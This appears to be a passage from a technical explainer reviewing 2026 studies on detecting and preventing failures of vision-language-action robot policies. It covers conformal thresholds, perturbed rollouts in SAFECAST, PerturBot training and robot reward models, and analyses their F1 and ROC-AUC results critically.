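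The alarm also needs a threshold. Developers set it by conformal prediction, which uses held-out rollouts to limit the rate of false alarms. This step is also called calibration, although it doesn't make the risk scores match the actual frequency of failure. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a simple version with one constant threshold. Take $n$ successful rollouts, note the highest risk score in each, and sort these scores. For a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

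$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 rollouts and a level of 10%, $k$ is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$. If a twentieth successful rollout comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is $2/20$, or 10%.

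This argument assumes that the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally probable. Clutter can break this condition. Suppose the 19 scores are 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.38, which puts the threshold at 0.36. Suppose also that a cluttered table adds 0.10 to every risk score, even when the robot succeeds. If we repeated the 19 rollouts with clutter and all still succeeded, six scores would exceed 0.36, a false alarm rate of 32%.

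Calibrating on cluttered rollouts instead would raise the threshold to 0.46 and bring false alarms back to about 10%. But the detector would then miss a failure that scored 0.40. Training the probe so that harmless clutter doesn't raise its scores would be better. Clutter could also lower the scores, in which case the original threshold would miss failures.

SAFE uses a threshold that varies over time, equal to the average score of successful rollouts at each step plus a margin. Under exchangeability, a new successful rollout's score stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee does not cover missed failures, and a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. When the researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, the false alarm rate was close to the target on two of five benchmarks and above it on the other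 three.

### Adding perturbed rollouts

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) kept SAFE's design but changed its data. They tested two policies, OpenVLA and π0, on simulated tasks that involve moving a black bowl to a plate. They also tested π0 and a related policy, π0-FAST, on a real robot arm.

In the simulator, they altered the scene by adding distractor objects that the instruction never mentioned and that did not block the arm's usual path. They altered the instruction by having ChatGPT write three paraphrases for each task. For one task, two paraphrases began "Pick up the black bowl from the center of the table" and "Grab the black bowl from the middle of the table". On the real robot they also changed the background, and some rollouts combined a new scene with a new instruction.

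They then reran the policy under each altered condition and recorded whether it succeeded. The rerun is necessary because a distractor may cause the policy to fail at a task it completed before, which would make the old label wrong.

A program also removed near-duplicates from the rollouts considered for probe training. It compared the path of the robot's hand in each new rollout with the accepted paths for the same task and outcome, using dynamic time warping, which can match two paths even when one is slower. It rejected any rollout whose average distance from an accepted one was below a fixed limit. The remaining rollouts could go into probe training, and a separate set of perturbed rollouts could go into calibration.

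Most of these edits change the instruction or the scene but not the expected behavior, in the terms of Anwar and colleagues, whereas most edits in the original contrast sets change the correct answer. The detector's label can still change, because it indicates whether the robot fails. However, a success in a clean scene and a failure in a cluttered one are not a minimal pair. The arm may move differently starting at the first step, so the activations can differ in many ways unrelated to the cause of the failure.

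### Results in four settings

The simulated tests used 2,406 rollouts per policy from LIBERO-Plus, a version of the simulated tasks with altered conditions. The real tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions.

The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of failures the detector catches). The table gives the average over nine alarm levels, from 10% to 90%, and 30 random seeds. The first row is for an alarm that sounds in every rollout.

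| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Perturbed training | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Perturbed calibration | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but for the real π0 policy, every detector did worse than always predicting failure, which had an F1 of 0.732. SAFECAST's best F1 across alarm levels was 0.665, at the 90% level. If a share $p$ of rollouts fail, always predicting failure has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. A score of 0.732 therefore means that about 58% of the real π0 rollouts failed. An alarm that always sounds would be useless in practice, but it gets a high F1 when failures are common.

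At the 10% level, where there should be few false alarms, SAFE's F1 for the real π0 policy was only 0.169. If its alarms were at least as accurate as random ones, it caught about one failure in ten. On the same assumption, SAFECAST caught about one in five, and the detector with only perturbed training caught about one in three.

Perturbed training helped more than perturbed calibration in every setting. Adding perturbed calibration to perturbed training made little difference in simulation and lowered F1 on the real robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues write that the real π0 policy gained most from perturbed training and π0-FAST more from perturbed calibration. The F1 scores support the claim about π0 but not the one about π0-FAST, for which perturbed training raised F1 by 0.063 and perturbed calibration by 0.006.

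### Why the ROC-AUC scores look so low

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, which is normally the same as the AUC measure used for confidence. Guessing scores 0.5 on that measure, and some of their scores are far lower.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.327 | 0.594 | 0.263 | 0.550 |
| Perturbed training | 0.428 | 0.651 | 0.265 | 0.662 |
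| Perturbed calibration | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.342 | 0.658 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.447 | 0.801 | 0.381 | 0.666 |

A standard ROC curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes that set off a false alarm, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve covers false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The curve here has only nine points, and the reported area matches the area under the curve between the first and last points. If the false alarm rate ran from 10% to 60% across those points, a detector that caught every failure would score only 0.5.

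The simulated π0 results show the effect clearly. According to an appendix, nearly all the detectors for this policy caught every failure at every alarm level, so we can calculate the false alarms from F1. At the 10% level, SAFE's F1 was 0.807, which implies false alarms in about 410 of the 1,546 successful rollouts, or 27%. SAFECAST's F1 was 0.895, which implies about 200, or 13%. At the 90% level, the rates were 59% for SAFE and 58% for SAFECAST. The reported ROC-AUC scores, 0.33 for SAFE and 0.45 for SAFECAST, match the difference between each detector's rates at these two levels. On the usual scale, the scores would be at least 0.73 and 0.87.

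For simulated π0, SAFE's threshold produced far more false alarms than intended, as in the example with the cluttered table, and the perturbed rollouts removed about half of them. Using these rollouts only for training or only for calibration gave about 15%. ROC-AUC also improved, but the size of the improvement depends on where the nine thresholds fall, which also affects some of the comparisons between methods. For the real π0 policy, training on perturbed rollouts gave the best F1 but barely improved ROC-AUC.

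The largest gain in ROC-AUC, from 0.594 to 0.801 for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after a correction for twelve comparisons, but SAFECAST's gains in the other three settings were.

### Combining edits, and training in simulation

Rajaprakash and colleagues found that combining visual edits (distractors) with language edits (paraphrases) worked better than using either alone. For OpenVLA, the best F1 at any alarm level was 0.922 with visual edits and 0.959 with both. The combination also gave the best F1 for simulated π0. But on a version of ROC-AUC averaged over the alarm levels, π0 scored 0.469 with visual edits, 0.441 with language edits and 0.282 with both. They suggest that the unequal numbers of successes and failures partly explain π0's unusual ROC-AUC results, and the measure's dependence on the thresholds could be another cause.

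Rollouts are much easier to collect in simulation than on a real robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues therefore trained a probe for π0 only on simulated rollouts, set its threshold with perturbed real ones, and tested it on the real robot. Its F1 was 0.523, compared with 0.478 for a probe trained and calibrated only on real data. This suggests that a larger simulated training set can make up for the differences between simulation and reality. But the score is slightly below the 0.541 from SAFECAST with real training data, and well below the 0.732 from always predicting failure.

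### More failures or more useful ones?

Perturbed rollouts also add failures to the training data. The table shows how many rollouts of each kind were used for probe training.

| Setting | Unperturbed successes | Unperturbed failures | Perturbed successes | Perturbed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 436 | 16 | 72 | 15 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 369 | 81 | 144 | 112 |
| π0, real | 17 | 27 | 6 | 26 |
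| π0-FAST, real | 25 | 22 | 13 | 18 |

For simulated π0, the number of failures rose from 16 to 31. A probe trained on 16 failures would probably improve with 15 more of any kind. To separate the two explanations, we would need a probe trained on equally many additional unperturbed rollouts with the same number of failures, which Rajaprakash and colleagues do not report. When they compare different collections of perturbed rollouts, they keep the number of training updates fixed, which controls for the length of training but not for the variety of failures.

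Some indirect evidence suggests that the type of edit matters. The experiments also included changes to the lighting and to the table's color and texture, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Collections that pooled these edits generally did worse than the original distractors and paraphrases. ROC-AUC for π0 was again the exception.

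They tried only one kind of edit that reverses the task, telling the robot to put the bowl anywhere except on the plate. Of their edits, this one is closest to the label-changing edits of the original contrast sets. It did not improve F1 over SAFECAST for either policy. With this instruction, π0's success rate fell from above 90% to between 50% and 60%, apparently because the policy often ignored the word "except" and put the bowl on the plate as usual.

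### What happens to the guarantee

Perturbed rollouts can bring the false alarm rate closer to its target, but they don't restore the guarantee. The guarantee would hold only if new rollouts came from the same mixture as the calibration set, with the same proportions of clean scenes, distractors and paraphrases. Even then, a 10% limit would apply to the mixture as a whole, and the rate in cluttered scenes alone could be higher. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method improves calibration only empirically and may fail on changes it did not include.

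Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how often such limits on false alarms hold on new tasks. The false alarm rate stayed within its limit in 0% to 21% of runs with earlier detectors, depending on the setting, and in 40% to 86% with their own. Their detector's threshold must keep false alarms within a limit on the calibration data and also catch a minimum share of failures in time. This is evidently safer than limiting false alarms alone, but it still doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold on new tasks.

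They also point out that an alarm is most useful before the failure. SAFECAST's F1 gives full credit for an alarm at any point in a failed rollout, even after the robot has dropped the object. Podolinsky and colleagues marked the moment of failure in their data and trained their probe only on the steps before it. On new tasks, this improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the strongest earlier method.

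### Training the robot policy on perturbed inputs

Another approach is to prevent failures by training the policy itself on altered inputs, as Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) did in *Perturbot* with a policy called π0.5. They argue that successful demonstrations teach shortcuts. The wrist camera nearly always shows the target close up, so the policy may reach for whatever is closest. The arm nearly always lifts after the gripper closes, so the policy may lift even when it has grasped nothing.

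PerturBot changes the training data in three ways. It inserts distractor objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so the recorded movement is still correct. It makes some instructions more detailed, for example by saying which mug to grasp and by which part. It also adds pieces of random and failed rollouts, with new instructions that describe what the robot actually did in each piece.

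The table shows results, in percent, for a real robot that had to put a named object in a named container. The first column is the success rate over 50 arrangements. The other columns come from separate sets of 50 trials and show how often the policy reached for a distractor and how often it lifted after an empty grasp.

| Training data | Success | Reached for distractor | Lifted after empty grasp |
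|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42 | 68 | 82 |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| Distractors placed anywhere | 40 | 50 | 82 |
| Distractors away from the grasp path | 52 | 36 | 80 |
| Ordinary paraphrases | 44 | 66 | 82 |
| Detailed instructions | 54 | 62 | 78 |
| Extra successful rollouts | 46 | 66 | 80 |
| Pieces of random and failed rollouts | 56 | 64 | 44 |
| All three changes (PerturBot) | 84 | 20 | 24 |

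This study has a control that SAFECAST lacks. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised success by only six points, so the 42-point gain from PerturBot can't be due to extra data alone. The effects of the individual changes on success are less certain, because a ten-point difference is only five arrangements. In the separate trials, which give clearer evidence, off-path distractors mainly reduced reaching for the wrong object, and the random and failed rollouts mainly reduced lifting with an empty gripper.

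Placing distractors anywhere in the scene did not raise success. Some lay in the path of the grasp, so the recorded movement was no longer correct, much like a wrong label on an edited text. SAFECAST avoids this problem by running the policy again. PerturBot reuses old recordings, so it has to reject edits that would require a different movement.

A policy could also avoid distractors by ignoring its wrist camera. When Liu and colleagues removed the camera, the policy reached for the distractor only 12% of the time, but it chose the object named in the instruction only 48% of the time. PerturBot chose it 90% of the time. They therefore designed a score that uses both kinds of edit. Let $R$ be how much the policy's planned movement changes when it should stay the same, and $S$ the share of the required change that it makes when it should change. With both limited to the range from 0 to 1,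 the score is

$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores every edit has $R = 0$ and $S = 0$, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ability to avoid these failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary success rate.

### The same video with a different instruction

Reward models for robots are similar to failure detectors. They judge a finished rollout from its video and instruction, and developers use their scores to train policies by reinforcement learning. Collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, which leaves few failures to train a reward model on. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) produced failures by keeping a successful video and changing the instruction. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, and the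 rollout gets partial credit because the robot moved the pepper. If the new instruction is to clean the pot, the rollout gets no credit.

These are label-changing edits in the original sense, and they need no new rollout. Lee and colleagues also cut off successful videos before the robot had finished. A vision-language model checked both kinds of example before training, and people checked the examples in the test set.

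The reward models score each rollout from 1 to 5. The table shows the average error of a model with 4 billion parameters. RoboArena is the part of the test set that contains natural successes and failures.

| Training data | Whole test set | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No robot reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Original videos only | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| With changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
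| With changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training on the generated failures greatly reduced the error on the whole test set, but much of that set consists of failures generated in the same way. It made almost no difference on natural rollouts. The original training data already included natural failures from RoboArena, which may have been enough for that robot. So the evidence doesn't show that changed instructions help a reward model recognize natural failures on robots when it has no examples of such failures from them.

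Lee and colleagues used a larger reward model, trained on the full data, to train a real robot arm on two new tasks. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. The final success rates were 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards, and 10% and 45% when Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with a reward model trained without the generated failures, so we don't know how much the changed instructions contributed.

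*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a similar model to estimate the probability that a rollout succeeded. Some of the failures in its training data were also shortened videos or videos with mismatched instructions. On held-out rollouts from a familiar type of robot, training reduced the model's expected calibration error from 0.114 to 0.032. On rollouts from new laboratories and robots, the error after training was 0.148, and the model was no better at separating successes from failures than before.
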